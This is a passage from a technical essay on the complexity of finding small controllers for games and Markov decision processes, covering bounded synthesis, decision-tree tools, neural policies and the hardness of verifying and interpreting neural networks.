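Fearnley and colleagues point out that, by their theorems, anyone who proved that some family of CTL formulas has no small controllers would also prove PSPACE ≠ EXPTIME. Similarly, proving that a family has no small and fast controllers would prove that EXPTIME isn't part of P/poly. Both results seem extremely difficult to prove. On Computational Complexity, Fortnow describes a similar difficulty with P ≠ NP, where one would have to show that "every possible set of weights" fails to solve some problem in NP. Fearnley and colleagues take the difficulty as a sign that most CTL formulas, especially those that arise in practice, may have small and fast controllers.

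Dziembowski, Jurdziński and Walukiewicz had earlier met a similar obstacle in *How Much Memory is Needed to Win Infinite Games?*. In one of their games, B keeps naming numbers from 1 to n, and A answers each with a number of its own. A wins if the largest number that A names infinitely often equals how many different numbers B names infinitely often. A single automaton needs at least n! states to win, about 3.6 million for n = 10. But A can also win with n small automata that run in parallel and together store B's numbers in order of most recent use, plus one more to coordinate them. Their total size is polynomial in n.

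A counting argument shows that some games have no winning strategy of this compact kind. But a concrete example would require an explicit function that polynomial-size Boolean formulas can't compute, and finding one was a major open problem at the time.

The difficulty of verifying examples is weak evidence that they are rare. The formulas about alternating machines are completely explicit, and if EXPTIME isn't part of P/poly, the ones written for a machine that can simulate all others have no small and fast controllers. So we already have a good candidate and lack only the proof. A better reason for optimism is that these formulas require a controller to predict the outcome of an exponentially long computation before it starts, and few engineering specifications require anything like that. Planning far ahead against a capable opponent may come closer.

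### The open questions in late 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have proved or refuted either PSPACE = EXPTIME or EXPTIME ⊆ P/poly. The closest recent AI result is VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic's version proves that algebraic circuits, which can only add and multiply, need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this result doesn't provide a technique for separating the traditional complexity classes, because ordinary circuits may be much more powerful than algebraic ones.

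The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows that a standard assumption can be wrong. But the new algorithm, described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), still takes much more than polynomial time, and EXPTIME ⊆ P/poly would require a far greater improvement on much harder problems. Even for P ≠ NP, the refutation lowered Aaronson's confidence only from 97 to 95 per cent.

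Lower bounds may become easier to prove, which would weaken the optimistic reading of the theorems. In November OpenAI proved that the fastest way to multiply two n × n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps. Aaronson had not expected any lower bound above n² to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

A proof of P ≠ NP would not settle either question by itself. A proof that some NP problem has no polynomial-size circuits would settle the question about P/poly by showing that EXPTIME, which contains NP, is not contained in P/poly. A proof that P = NP would give the same answer. As Fearnley and colleagues note, EXPTIME ⊆ P/poly would put EXPTIME inside the polynomial hierarchy. If P = NP, that hierarchy equals P, which is provably smaller than EXPTIME. In that case, a polynomial-time algorithm could find the smallest winning strategy on any explicit arena, but some succinct specifications would have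 no small and fast controller.

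## How small controllers are found in practice

Unless P = NP, no algorithm can be fast on every game and always return a controller close to the smallest. Practical tools can therefore either guarantee the smallest controller but may take exponential time, or always be fast but guarantee nothing about size. In many applications neither limitation matters much, because the systems people want to control are far more regular than the games in the hardness proofs.

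### Raising the limit one state at a time

Bounded synthesis searches for a correct controller with one state, then with two states, and so on until it finds one. *Bounded Synthesis* (Finkbeiner and Schewe, 2013) presents the method for LTL specifications. The lecture notes *Reactive Synthesis* explain it using an arbiter, a circuit that shares a bus between two clients. Either client can request the bus at any time. The arbiter must eventually grant every request and must never grant the bus to both clients at once.

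The method first translates the negation of the specification into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, which accepts exactly the runs that violate the specification. It then repeats the following steps, starting with n = 1:

1. Write a Boolean formula whose variables describe an unknown Mealy machine with n states. They fix the next state and the output for each state and input.
2. Add variables that assign a number to every pair of a machine state and an automaton state that can occur together.
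3. Require that the number never falls from one pair to the next, and that it rises whenever the automaton enters an accepting state.
4. Give the formula to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a satisfying assignment. If there is one, it describes a correct controller. If not, increase n by one and start again.

The numbers ensure that the machine is correct. If some run violated the specification, a loop of pairs would pass through an accepting state. The number would then have to be larger at the end of the loop than at the start, which is impossible because both are the same pair. If there is no such loop, a valid numbering assigns each pair the maximum number of accepting states that a path to it can visit. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when a correct machine with n states exists, and the solution includes a certificate that the machine is correct.

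For the arbiter, the solver finds no solution with n = 1, because a machine with one state always gives the same output for the same input. If both clients keep requesting the bus, the machine can't grant it to both, so at least one client waits forever.

A solution exists with n = 2. The first state grants the bus to client 1, and the machine moves to the second state as soon as client 2 makes a request. The second state grants the bus to client 2 until client 1 makes a request. No client waits more than one step. Pairs in which no client is waiting can be numbered 1, and pairs in which a client is waiting can be numbered 2.

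The arbiter has four possible inputs and four possible outputs, so there are 256 machines with one state, about 17 million with two and about 9 trillion with three. A SAT solver doesn't try them one by one, but it may still need exponential time.

In return, the result has the fewest states possible. Any smaller machine could be padded with unreachable states until it had n − 1, so if no machine with n − 1 states works, no smaller one does either. Many SAT solvers can write out a proof that a formula has no solution. When the formula encodes the search for a controller with n − 1 states, that proof certifies that n is minimal. Such proofs can't always be short unless NP = coNP, but a few lines are enough for the arbiter.

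If no correct controller exists, the search could go on for a very long time. Every achievable LTL specification has a controller with at most doubly exponentially many states, so in theory the search could stop at that size. In practice, a tool can also search in parallel for an environment that defeats every controller, and stop if it finds one.

The older game-based method translates the specification formula into a deterministic automaton that can be doubly exponentially larger, even when a two-state controller would be enough. Bounded synthesis needs only a nondeterministic automaton, which is at most exponentially larger than the formula, and most of the remaining computation depends on the size of the controller. *Reactive Synthesis* calls such algorithms output-sensitive.

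The same approach can limit other features of the controller. An extension called bounded cycle synthesis minimises the number of loops as well as the number of states. A controller can have exponentially more loops than states, and someone who has to read it may care about both.

### Small circuits with many states

Bounded synthesis works badly when a small controller has many states. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) gives an example from the 2025 reactive synthesis competition, a specification for a circuit that watches 27 clients and must send a signal once all of them have finished since its last signal.

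This controller needs a separate state for every possible set of finished clients except the full set, because otherwise it would sometimes send the signal too early or not at all. It therefore has at least 2²⁷ − 1 states, or about 134 million, and bounded synthesis would have to fail at every smaller state limit before finding it. But 18 lines of Verilog, a hardware description language, can define a correct circuit with one 27-bit register.

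In *Natural Synthesis*, language models write such programs directly. A model checker then tests each program against every possible behaviour of the environment. If it finds a violation, the language model receives the offending run and repairs the program. With up to two repairs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 1,467 of the competition's 1,586 specifications, compared with 1,297 for ltlsynt, the 2025 winner. The model checker guarantees that the accepted circuits are correct, but nothing guarantees that they are small.

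These results count solved specifications, so they don't show which tool builds smaller circuits. *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* (2024), a report on the competition's 2018 to 2021 editions, also ranks solutions by size, measured as the total number of logic and memory elements. By that measure, the circuit for 27 clients is small, even though it has 134 million states.

### Learning from winning plays

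Neider's heuristic for safety games with labelled moves always runs in polynomial time. It is based on automata learning, in which one program, the learner, tries to identify an unknown set of words by querying another, the teacher. The learner can check whether a particular word belongs to the set and can propose an automaton for the whole set. If the proposal is wrong, the teacher returns a counterexample.

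Neider, in *Applications of Automata Learning in Verification and Synthesis*, uses finite sequences of moves as the words. The set contains every sequence that keeps the play among the winning positions. An automaton for this set is easy to build, with one state for each winning position and a sink state for everything else. But it allows every safe move, and a controller needs only one safe move at each turn. The method therefore stops the learner early:

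1. Compute the winning positions with the attractor algorithm.
2. Let the learner propose an automaton, beginning with a very small one.
3. Check whether the automaton is already a winning strategy. It must allow at least one move whenever it is A's turn, allow all of B's moves, and keep the play safe.
4. If it passes, stop. Otherwise, return a short counterexample, and let the learner propose a new automaton.

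The learner's proposed automata never get smaller, so it tries small ones first. Neider illustrates the possible reduction in size with a ring of n positions, all safe and all belonging to A. At each position A can play the move a, which leads to the next position. At the last position A can also play b, and both moves lead back to the start.

Suppose the ring has 1,000 positions. Every positional strategy visits all of them. The learner first proposes an automaton that allows no moves, and the teacher replies that A has to be able to play a. Nothing so far distinguishes the situation after a from the one before it, so the learner next proposes an automaton that allows a forever. This automaton wins and has two states, including the sink, while the automaton for all safe sequences has 1,001.

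Standard learning algorithms often miss such savings because they query every move from each new state they discover, and so tend to end up with the full automaton. Neider's modified versions treat a move as forbidden until a counterexample shows that it is needed.

The learned strategy never has more states than there are winning positions, plus one for the sink. It may be much larger than necessary, and unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can avoid this in every game. In practice the heuristic does better than this worst case. Neider reports that Ehlers and Moldovan compared it with methods based on SAT solving and integer programming, and found that it works particularly well when the strategy it learns is not positional.

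### Storing only the hardest positions

Geeraerts and colleagues keep the table of moves but leave out entries that the controller can compute from others. In the urn game, two and five both leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. A therefore puts in two balls when the urn holds either number, and one entry should be enough for both.

To make this precise, they compare positions by how hard they are for A. A position v covers a position v′ of the same player if v is bad, or if all of the following hold:

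- When A is to move, A can answer every move from v with a move from v′ that leads to a position at least as easy.
- When B is to move, B can answer every move from v′ with a move from v that leads to a position at least as hard for A.
- The position v′ is not bad.

"At least as easy" and "at least as hard" again refer to covering, so the comparison extends to the rest of the play. In the urn game, a position covers another if the same player is to move, the urn holds at least as many balls, and the remainders are equal. The arena needs the artificial moves from seven balls back to five and six because, without them, B would have options at four balls that B lacks at seven, and seven would not cover four.

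A maximal position is one that no other position covers. Among the winning positions where A moves, only five and six balls are maximal, so the table shrinks to two entries:

| Balls in the urn, A to move | Full table | Without lost positions | Maximal positions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | follow 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | follow 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | follow 6 |
| 4 | 1 or 2 | none | none |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
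| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | none | none |
| Number of entries | 7 | 5 | 2 |

Suppose the urn holds three balls. The controller looks for a stored position that covers three and finds six, from which the stored move leads to seven. It then needs a move from three to a position that seven covers. It can add one ball to reach four or two to reach five. Seven covers four but not five, so the controller adds one.

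The reduction is greater in larger games. With a heap of 3,002 balls instead of eight, A has 2,001 winning positions, but two entries are still enough.

Geeraerts and colleagues prove that one can always get a safe controller by starting from any winning strategy, listing the positions of A that play can reach under it, and keeping only the moves at the maximal ones. The controller can choose the remaining moves in any way that respects the covering relation and still win. The relation also speeds up the search for a winning strategy, because every position that covers a lost position is lost too. An algorithm can therefore skip large parts of an arena that is not written out in full.

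The theorem doesn't guarantee a small table. If no position covers another, the method saves nothing, and finding the smallest table of this kind is still NP-complete. The number of entries can also be misleading, because the controller has to evaluate the covering relation while it runs. In any safety game, one could let all of A's winning positions cover one another, and likewise all of B's. A single entry would then be enough, but the controller would have to solve the game again at every turn to find which moves lead to winning positions. Storing just an antichain of positions therefore helps only when the covering relation is easy to compute, as in the urn game, where it takes one division and one comparison.

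### Replacing tables with decision trees

A decision tree replaces the table with a series of questions about the current state, such as "is x at most 2?". Each answer leads to another question or to a move. One branch can cover thousands of states.

*dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that builds such trees for Markov decision processes, where chance takes the place of the opponent. After each of the controller's moves, fixed probabilities determine the next state. The controller is meant to maximise, for example, the chance of reaching a goal. The user chooses a tolerance ε, and the tree's result is within ε of the best possible.

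Their introductory example is a robot on a hillside that has to reach a repair site without hitting an obstacle. It can move in four directions, but each move has a 10 per cent chance of sending it south instead. The previous version of the tool, dtControl 2, represents an optimal controller as a tree of 33 nodes, counting both questions and moves. The new version needs 21 nodes for an equally good controller, partly because it ignores states that the robot never reaches. With a tolerance of 0.001, five nodes are enough for a controller that sends the robot up to the top edge, right to the far edge and then down. This route is slightly riskier than the best one because the robot may slide into an obstacle on its way up.

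The tool works in four stages:

1. A model checker called Storm calculates the best possible result and an optimal controller. The tool can then add other moves that are equally good.
2. The tool removes states in which the choice doesn't matter. These include unreachable states, states where every move is equally good, and states from which the best and the worst play differ by less than ε.
3. It builds a tree by repeatedly choosing the question that best separates states that need different moves. It can take these questions from the model's own source code.
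4. It tries replacing the lowest questions in the tree with single moves. Storm recalculates the result each time, and the tool keeps a replacement only if the result stays within ε of the optimum.

Storm's final check guarantees that the controller is good enough, but the tree may not be the smallest. Finding the smallest decision tree is itself NP-complete.

Kinská and colleagues ran the tool on 38 benchmarks in 12 configurations and took the smallest tree for each benchmark. This tree was at most half the size of the one from dtNESt, the strongest competitor, on 23 benchmarks, and more than ten times smaller on 10. With a tolerance of 0.01, a single node was enough for 18 benchmarks. A single-node tree specifies one move, and the controller picks at random whenever that move isn't available. The controller therefore needs the system to supply the available moves, and that information isn't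 counted in the tree's size.

Most of the improvement came with a very small tolerance. When the tool allowed no loss, it found trees with at most 15 nodes for 15 benchmarks. That rose to 28 benchmarks with a tolerance of one in a million and 30 with a tolerance of 0.01. But some benchmarks caused numerical problems when no loss was allowed, so part of the increase from 15 to 28 may be unrelated to the quality of the controllers.

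### Searching for the best small tree

The tool dtPaynt starts from the size limit instead. The user sets a maximum depth, which is the most questions allowed on any branch, and the tool looks for the decision tree with the best result within that depth (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025, *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*).

The tool starts with all the controllers that such trees can represent and calculates the best result in a larger, simpler class that contains them. If this result is no better than that of the best tree found so far, the tool can discard the whole set. Otherwise, a solver checks whether a tree of the permitted depth can represent the controller that achieves this result. If so, the tool stores the tree; if not, it splits the set into smaller ones and repeats the process on each.

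In one example, a robot has to leave a maze in as few steps as possible. The best controller takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth four. The best tree of depth two takes 13.3 steps, about 4 per cent more.

This search can also find trees that compressing a fixed controller would miss. In some experiments, a tree of depth two represented one optimal controller, while the optimal controller that Storm calculated needed a tree deeper than five. In safety games, too, a search can choose among different winning controllers.

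The guarantee takes a lot of computing time. In Kinská and colleagues' comparison, dtPaynt solved only 15 of the 38 benchmarks within 20 minutes, while dtControl 2+ε solved all but one. On nine benchmarks, dtPaynt also produced the larger tree. This is possible because its guarantee covers depth, not the number of nodes, and because the two tools can use different questions in their trees.

The exhaustive search is more useful for improving a tree that already exists. On a model with 1.5 million states, Andriushchenko and colleagues used dtPaynt to reduce a tree from 236 questions to 22, with a loss of less than 1 per cent. The competitor dtNESt applies this idea by building a tree with dtControl 2 and then using dtPaynt to shrink it one part at a time.

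### Why the hardness results allow these savings

The benchmarks seem very different from the worst cases behind the hardness results. In one benchmark, ten processes pass tokens around until only one token is left, and the controller decides which process acts next. The tree from dtControl 2 has 1,317 nodes and the one from dtNESt has 719. The new tool showed that no tree is needed, because the protocol reaches its goal with probability 1 whatever the controller does. In another benchmark, five processes compete for a shared resource. The tree from dtControl 2 has 171,373 nodes and the one from the new tool has one. Every choice is optimal here too, so the thousands of decisions in the larger trees were arbitrary.

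In a third example, the controller has more decisions to make. Two stations share a communication line, and the controller is meant to minimise the time until both have sent their messages. dtControl 2 produces a decision tree with 125 nodes, dtNESt produces one with 25, and the new tool produces one with five at a tolerance of 0.000001. At a tolerance of 0.01, the new tool also drops the rule for handling collisions, which leaves three nodes.

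The choice of benchmarks limits how far these results apply. Kinská and colleagues took 34 of the 38 from a standard collection and the other four from the tests of dtControl 2. They used only models written in the language PRISM, and the 34 have between 40,000 and 500,000 states. People wrote these models as short programs with a few variables, so a few questions about those variables are, unsurprisingly, often enough to control them. A game built from a difficult covering problem has no such regularity. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often small controllers exist in general, but good evidence that tables and older trees can be much more complicated than a controller has to be.

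The tolerance changes the task. Ehlers's theorem covers algorithms that may return a strategy larger than the smallest, but the strategy still has to win every time. A tree within 0.01 of the optimum may fail slightly more often than the best controller, so it can be smaller than every optimal tree. It then solves an easier problem, and its size is not evidence of how well an algorithm can approximate the original one.

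Only lossless savings carry over to safety games. If a controller has to avoid the bad states with certainty, the exact probabilities no longer matter, and the model becomes a safety game in which B can choose any possible outcome. The controller can still leave out unreachable states and irrelevant choices, as a partial strategy does.

Suppose the hypergraph game has 10,000 hyperedges and a smallest cover of ten vertices, one of which is needed for only 80 hyperedges, and each of A's positions also has a losing move. If the hyperedge were picked at random, a controller could leave out that vertex and its slide of 10,001 positions and fail at most 0.8 per cent of the time. If B picked the hyperedge, the same controller could lose every game, because B could always name one of those 80.

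## Where neural policies leave the finite-state model

A quadrotor is a drone with four rotors. Twelve numbers describe its state, three each for position, velocity, tilt and rate of rotation. A neural policy for it is a network that reads these numbers many times a second and returns a thrust for each motor. With two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the network has 5,252 weights and takes up about 21 kilobytes.

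Ehlers's theorem assumes a finite, fully listed arena, exactly known moves, a finite set of actions and an adversarial environment. It also measures a controller by the positions that play can reach. A neural policy breaks all of these assumptions, but some are easier to restore than others.

### Cutting the state into cells

Dividing each of the quadrotor's twelve coordinates into 10 cells gives a finite arena with 10¹² positions. A table that stores a one-byte move for each position takes up a terabyte, about 48 million times the size of the network.

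Solving the game also takes a lot of computation. If each motor has only two settings, the controller has 16 actions. The drone can be anywhere in its cell, so a single action may lead to two neighbouring cells in each coordinate, or 4,096 cells in all. The arena then has about 6.6 × 10¹⁶ moves, and computing the attractor at a billion moves per second would take about two years. Even this grid is coarse. In a room ten metres long, each cell is a metre wide, and halving the cell width in every coordinate multiplies the number of cells by 4,096.

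A result about the grid holds for the robot only if the abstraction is sound, meaning that the arena has a move from one cell to another whenever the robot can get from some point in the first to some point in the second. Suppose a drone drifts towards a wall at 0.4 metres per step, and the cells are one metre wide. A model that follows only the centre of each cell moves the drone from 0.5 to 0.9 metres, which is still in the same cell, so the drone never hits the wall in the model. A sound grid also includes the move into the next cell and lets B choose whether the drone stays or moves.

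This lets B make moves that are impossible in the real system. B could hold the drone in a cell that the drone would really leave within three steps, so A may lose on the grid even though a safe controller exists. Smaller cells reduce the problem but require more computation. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the same trade-off in current tools, which either take a long time to build a small abstraction or quickly build a very large one.

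A robot is safe when it follows a strategy that wins on a sound grid, but the grid doesn't establish how many cells a safe controller must visit. Even if every winning strategy on the grid needs a million cells, the robot may have a safe controller that visits far fewer, because a controller that reads exact coordinates doesn't have to beat the additional moves the grid gives B. The hardness theorem doesn't automatically apply to these grids either, because it shows only that some games are hard, and grids built from flight dynamics may not include any of them.

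### Models, actions and opponents

The attractor computation requires knowing where every move leads. Abate distinguishes fully known models, models with uncertain parameters, and black boxes, which one can study only through their inputs and outputs. Uncertain parameters fit into a game fairly well. If the drone's load is between one and two kilograms, B can choose the load, and a winning strategy is safe for the whole range. With a black box there is no arena. Tests can find a failure but can't rule one out, and "the smallest winning strategy" has no definite meaning until someone specifies a model.

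Real motors also have more than two settings. Restricting them to two doesn't endanger the robot, because it can carry out all 16 combinations, but a controller that uses finer settings might visit fewer positions. The size of the smallest strategy with two settings is therefore not a lower bound on the size of the robot's controller.

Continuous outputs can also be a handicap. Suppose a robot that can't stop has to steer around a post. A table needs two entries, one to steer left if the post is to the right and one to steer right if it is to the left. A network with a single steering output changes that output gradually as the robot's position changes, so at some position between the two cases the output is zero and the robot drives straight into the post. Adding weights doesn't remove that position. The usual remedy is to give the network one output per action and take the action with the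 highest score, which makes the choice finite again.

Training usually replaces the hostile environment with random disturbances. Whether the hardness result still applies depends on how often the controller may fail. In the hypergraph game with 10,000 hyperedges, suppose the environment picks a hyperedge uniformly at random and the controller may fail at most once in 20,000 games. The controller still has to handle every hyperedge, so its smallest strategy still corresponds to a smallest cover. If it may fail once in 100 games, it can ignore up to 100 hyperedges, and the theorem no longer applies.

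### Weights instead of states

The largest mismatch is in how the theorem measures size. Ehlers counts reachable positions, whereas the quadrotor's network has 5,252 weights however many positions it visits. The mismatch largely remains when a network has memory. A recurrent network carries numbers from one step to the next, and with D such numbers of k bits each, it is an automaton with 2^(kD) states, as Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) point out in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*. With 256 numbers of 16 bits, the number of states has 1,234 digits, so a lower bound of a billion states hardly constrains such a network.

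Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can be smaller still. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct transformers that recognise certain sets of sequences and whose size is polynomial in N, while the smallest automata for the same sets are doubly exponential in N. The construction lets a transformer check a counter that runs up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, which has 309 digits when N = 10. Recurrent networks for these sets must be exponentially larger than the transformers.

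### The network as a finite-state machine

Every neural network runs on digital hardware, so it is still a finite-state machine. The quadrotor's state, stored as twelve 32-bit numbers, has 2³⁸⁴ possible combinations, so its arena is finite and the theorems apply to it.

But the number of positions has 116 digits, so an algorithm that takes polynomial time in the size of this arena is useless. Engineers instead have a succinct description, which consists of a file of weights and a simulator. A checker can no longer search every position that the controller reaches, and deciding whether play can reach a bad position becomes PSPACE-complete. Measured against the length of the description, checking safety is thus at least as hard as finding the smallest strategy on an explicit arena, even when the policy is small and fast.

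### Checking a single step

Verification is difficult even before the policy moves the robot. Most networks are built from ReLU neurons, which add up their weighted inputs and a constant, then output the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The basic verification question is whether any input in a given range produces a bad output.

A Boolean formula turns into such a network quite directly. Take the three clauses (v₁ or v₂ or not v₃), (not v₁ or v₂) and (not v₂ or v₃), and let each variable be a number between 0 and 1. The network adds up two kinds of terms:

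- For each variable v, the term v − ReLU(2v − 1) is zero if v is 0 or 1, and positive in between.
- The clauses contribute ReLU(v₃ − v₁ − v₂), ReLU(v₁ − v₂) and ReLU(v₂ − v₃). When the variables are 0 or 1, each term is zero if its clause is true and 1 if it is false.

The total is zero exactly when the input is a satisfying assignment, such as 0, 1, 1. If an output of zero stands for a crash, finding an input that causes a crash means finding a satisfying assignment, which is NP-hard in general. Deciding whether such an input exists is also in NP, because running the network on a proposed input shows whether it causes a crash.

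Safety is the opposite claim, that no input causes a crash, so it is coNP-complete. If every safe network had a short, quickly checkable safety certificate, NP would equal coNP. This obstacle affects proofs of safety for a neural policy, even for a single step and with no attempt to shrink the network, whereas on an explicit arena it affects only proofs of minimality.

Verification is hard even for narrow networks. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove that it is NP-complete for networks with one input and four neurons per layer. Earlier proofs used a separate neuron for each variable, as above. Bournez and colleagues instead write the whole assignment as the digits of one number in base 4, with 1 for true and 3 for false. "True, false, true" becomes 0.131 in base 4, or 29/64. Leaving out the digits 0 and 2 creates gaps between the valid numbers.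 The network needs these gaps because it is continuous and, like the robot in front of the post, can't jump from one answer to another.

The remaining difficulty is that an input can be any number between 0 and 1, including numbers that encode no assignment. Bournez and colleagues add a small network that outputs zero only very close to the 2ⁿ valid codes for n variables. This network applies the same simple function n times, and the set of inputs it accepts looks like a fractal. The complete network is narrow, and its depth is polynomial in the size of the formula. Networks with one neuron per layer are easy to verify, but how hard it is to verify networks with two or three neurons per layer is an open question when inputs are arbitrary.

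A network with few layers and few inputs is easier to check by brute force. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear on each, so a checker can go through them one by one. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, bound the number of regions at about n^((ℓ−1)d) for a network with ℓ layers, d inputs and at most n neurons per hidden layer. For the quadrotor's network, the bound is 64²⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³.

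Froese and colleagues' proof that this brute-force method is essentially optimal assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but their other hardness results do not. Approximating a network's largest output within any constant factor is NP-hard, so even a rough estimate of the worst case may be infeasible to compute. Froese and colleagues also show that an algorithm whose running time is a polynomial multiplied by some function of d would contradict a weaker, standard assumption in complexity theory.

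### Other networks and other arithmetic

If each neuron passed on its weighted sum without applying a ReLU, the whole network would be a linear function. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reduces verification of such networks to linear programming, which takes polynomial time. With smooth activation functions, it may be unclear whether a verification algorithm exists. *Verisig* (2018) proves that one exists for networks with one hidden layer, but for deeper networks the proof assumes Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about the exponential function.

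Linear networks also become hard to verify if the weights are uncertain, for example because analogue hardware stores them imprecisely. The output then depends on products of unknown weights from different layers. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that, even for arbitrarily small tolerances, looking for a violation is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

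Most verification tools assume exact real numbers, but chips round them. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) cites work by Jia and Rinard in which this mismatch invalidated formal guarantees. A proof about the idealised network may therefore not hold for the deployed one. Accounting for rounding doesn't make the problem much harder in theory when the conditions on the output are linear, since finding a violation remains in NP. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that the problem becomes PSPACE-hard if the conditions can refer to individual bits in certain ways.

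Transformers are harder to verify because they accept input sequences of any length. Suppose a transformer outputs "yes" whenever it would issue a dangerous command. Checking its safety then means deciding whether any sequence produces a "yes". Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that this problem is EXPSPACE-complete for a simplified transformer in which each position attends to only one other position. EXPSPACE is provably larger than P, so this result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unconditionally, whereas the NP-hardness results do so only if P ≠ NP.

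In the proof, the transformer reads a long list of binary numbers (0000, 0001, 0010 and so on), each followed by a symbol. It checks that the numbers are consecutive and that neighbouring symbols fit together. With N-bit numbers, these checks can verify the computation of a machine with about 2ᴺ memory cells. The shortest sequence the transformer accepts can be doubly exponentially long, far beyond any real context window. If the question covers only sequences up to a length polynomial in the transformer's size, an accepted sequence is short enough to write down and test, so the problem is back in NP.

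### Checking the whole flight

Each action changes the next input, so a safe first step doesn't guarantee a safe flight. If the physics are linear between control steps and the flight has a fixed number of steps, a verifier can treat the whole flight as a single network. A ten-second flight with 50 decisions per second becomes 500 copies of the policy, connected by 500 copies of the physics. Deciding whether a crash is possible is still in NP, but the network is 500 times as deep.

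Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide for every neural-network control system whether it ever reaches a bad state. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves this even for trivial physics and fixed-depth networks with three inputs and three outputs. Such a network can imitate a two-counter machine, a program that increments, decrements and tests two whole numbers of unlimited size. These machines can carry out any computation, so an algorithm that could always predict whether the system reaches a bad state would solve the halting problem.

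For any correct checker, some safe systems therefore have no certificate of any length. Simulating such a system will eventually reveal a crash if there is one. If every safe system also had a finite certificate, a computer could decide safety by running the simulation and searching for certificates at the same time, but no algorithm can decide safety for all these systems. On a real chip the counters can't grow forever, so the question is decidable again, but it is the PSPACE-complete problem described above.

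Whether a system with non-linear physics can reach a bad state is undecidable, even over a limited time and whatever kind of controller is used. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) makes this point about ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Practical tools therefore compute a set that is certain to contain every state the system can reach. If this set contains no bad state, the system is safe; otherwise the result is inconclusive.

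The set can easily become too large. Suppose a robot's position x relative to its target lies between −1 and 1, and the controller moves it by −x/2 at each step. The distance to the target halves every time, so after ten steps it is below 0.001. A tool that tracks only the separate ranges of x and the move, −1 to 1 and −½ to ½, has to allow for any position between −1.5 and 1.5 after the first step. After ten steps, its range extends to about 58 on either side of the target. *POLAR-Express* (2023) avoids much of this growth by tracking how the variables depend on one another from step to step.

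### The smallest network that fits a list of examples

Ehlers's theorem doesn't cover the number of weights, but related results do. Suppose a controller has 20 yes-or-no sensors, and a table with about a million rows shows for each combination of readings whether the controller must act, must not act or may do either. Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) proves that finding the smallest circuit that agrees with the table is NP-hard, even if the circuit may be up to (log N)^ε times the smallest size, where N is the number of rows and ε is some small positive constant. The proof uses randomised reductions, so a fast algorithm for this task would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP.

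The result depends on the "may do either" rows. When Hirahara wrote, it was a long-standing open question whether the problem is also NP-hard for complete tables.

The theorem is about circuits and programs, but it extends to neural networks if one counts the bits in the network's file. The reduction produces tables of two kinds:

1. For the first kind, a circuit with s/log s gates agrees with the table. A few neurons can replace each gate, and recording where a neuron's inputs come from takes about log s bits. The file for the whole network therefore has about s bits, up to a constant factor.
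2. For the second kind, no program with fewer than s·(log N)^ε bits does much better than guessing. A network's file together with a fixed program that runs it is itself a program, so no much smaller file can agree with the table either.

An algorithm that found a file close to the smallest possible size could tell the two kinds of table apart. The factor is only a small power of log₂ N, though. With a million rows, log₂ N is about 20, so the factor is not much more than 1. It eventually exceeds any constant, but only for extremely large tables.

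Another of Hirahara's theorems concerns examples generated by a circuit, which can produce as many as one wants. Finding a rule that fits all of them is easy, because it only requires solving a system of linear equations. Deciding whether a short program fits them is NP-hard, even when the only other possibility is that no program of nearly that length does, however long it runs. Safety games are similar in that finding a winning strategy is easy but finding a small one is hard.

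### The few inputs that decide an action

One can ask for a short reason for a single action instead of shrinking the whole policy. If the values of three of a controller's 100 yes-or-no inputs guarantee that it brakes, whatever the other 97 are, an inspector needs to look only at those three. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard such questions are to answer for different kinds of model, including perceptrons (single neurons) and decision diagrams (decision trees whose branches may merge again, with no input tested twice on any path).

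| Question about one decision | Decision diagram | Perceptron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs reverse it? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs guarantee it? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Do some k inputs guarantee it? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The second row shows another reason to convert a policy into a decision tree. Even if it takes up more space than the network, a computer can use the tree to quickly check a claim about what guarantees an action.

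Short reasons remain hard to find even when a small risk of error is allowed. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, study how to find a small set of inputs that determines the output with a given probability when the others are random. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest set, where d is the number of inputs and α is any positive constant. Simply taking all the inputs comes within a factor of d, so no such algorithm can guarantee a much better result. This holds even if the algorithm may return sets that fall slightly short of the required probability.

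### The smallest working part of a network

Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks look for circuits, here meaning parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour on their own. They fix the outputs of all other neurons, for instance at zero, and check whether the behaviour remains. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) examine many versions of this search in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. Some can be solved in polynomial time, while others are NP-complete, Σ₂ᵖ-complete or hard even to approximate.

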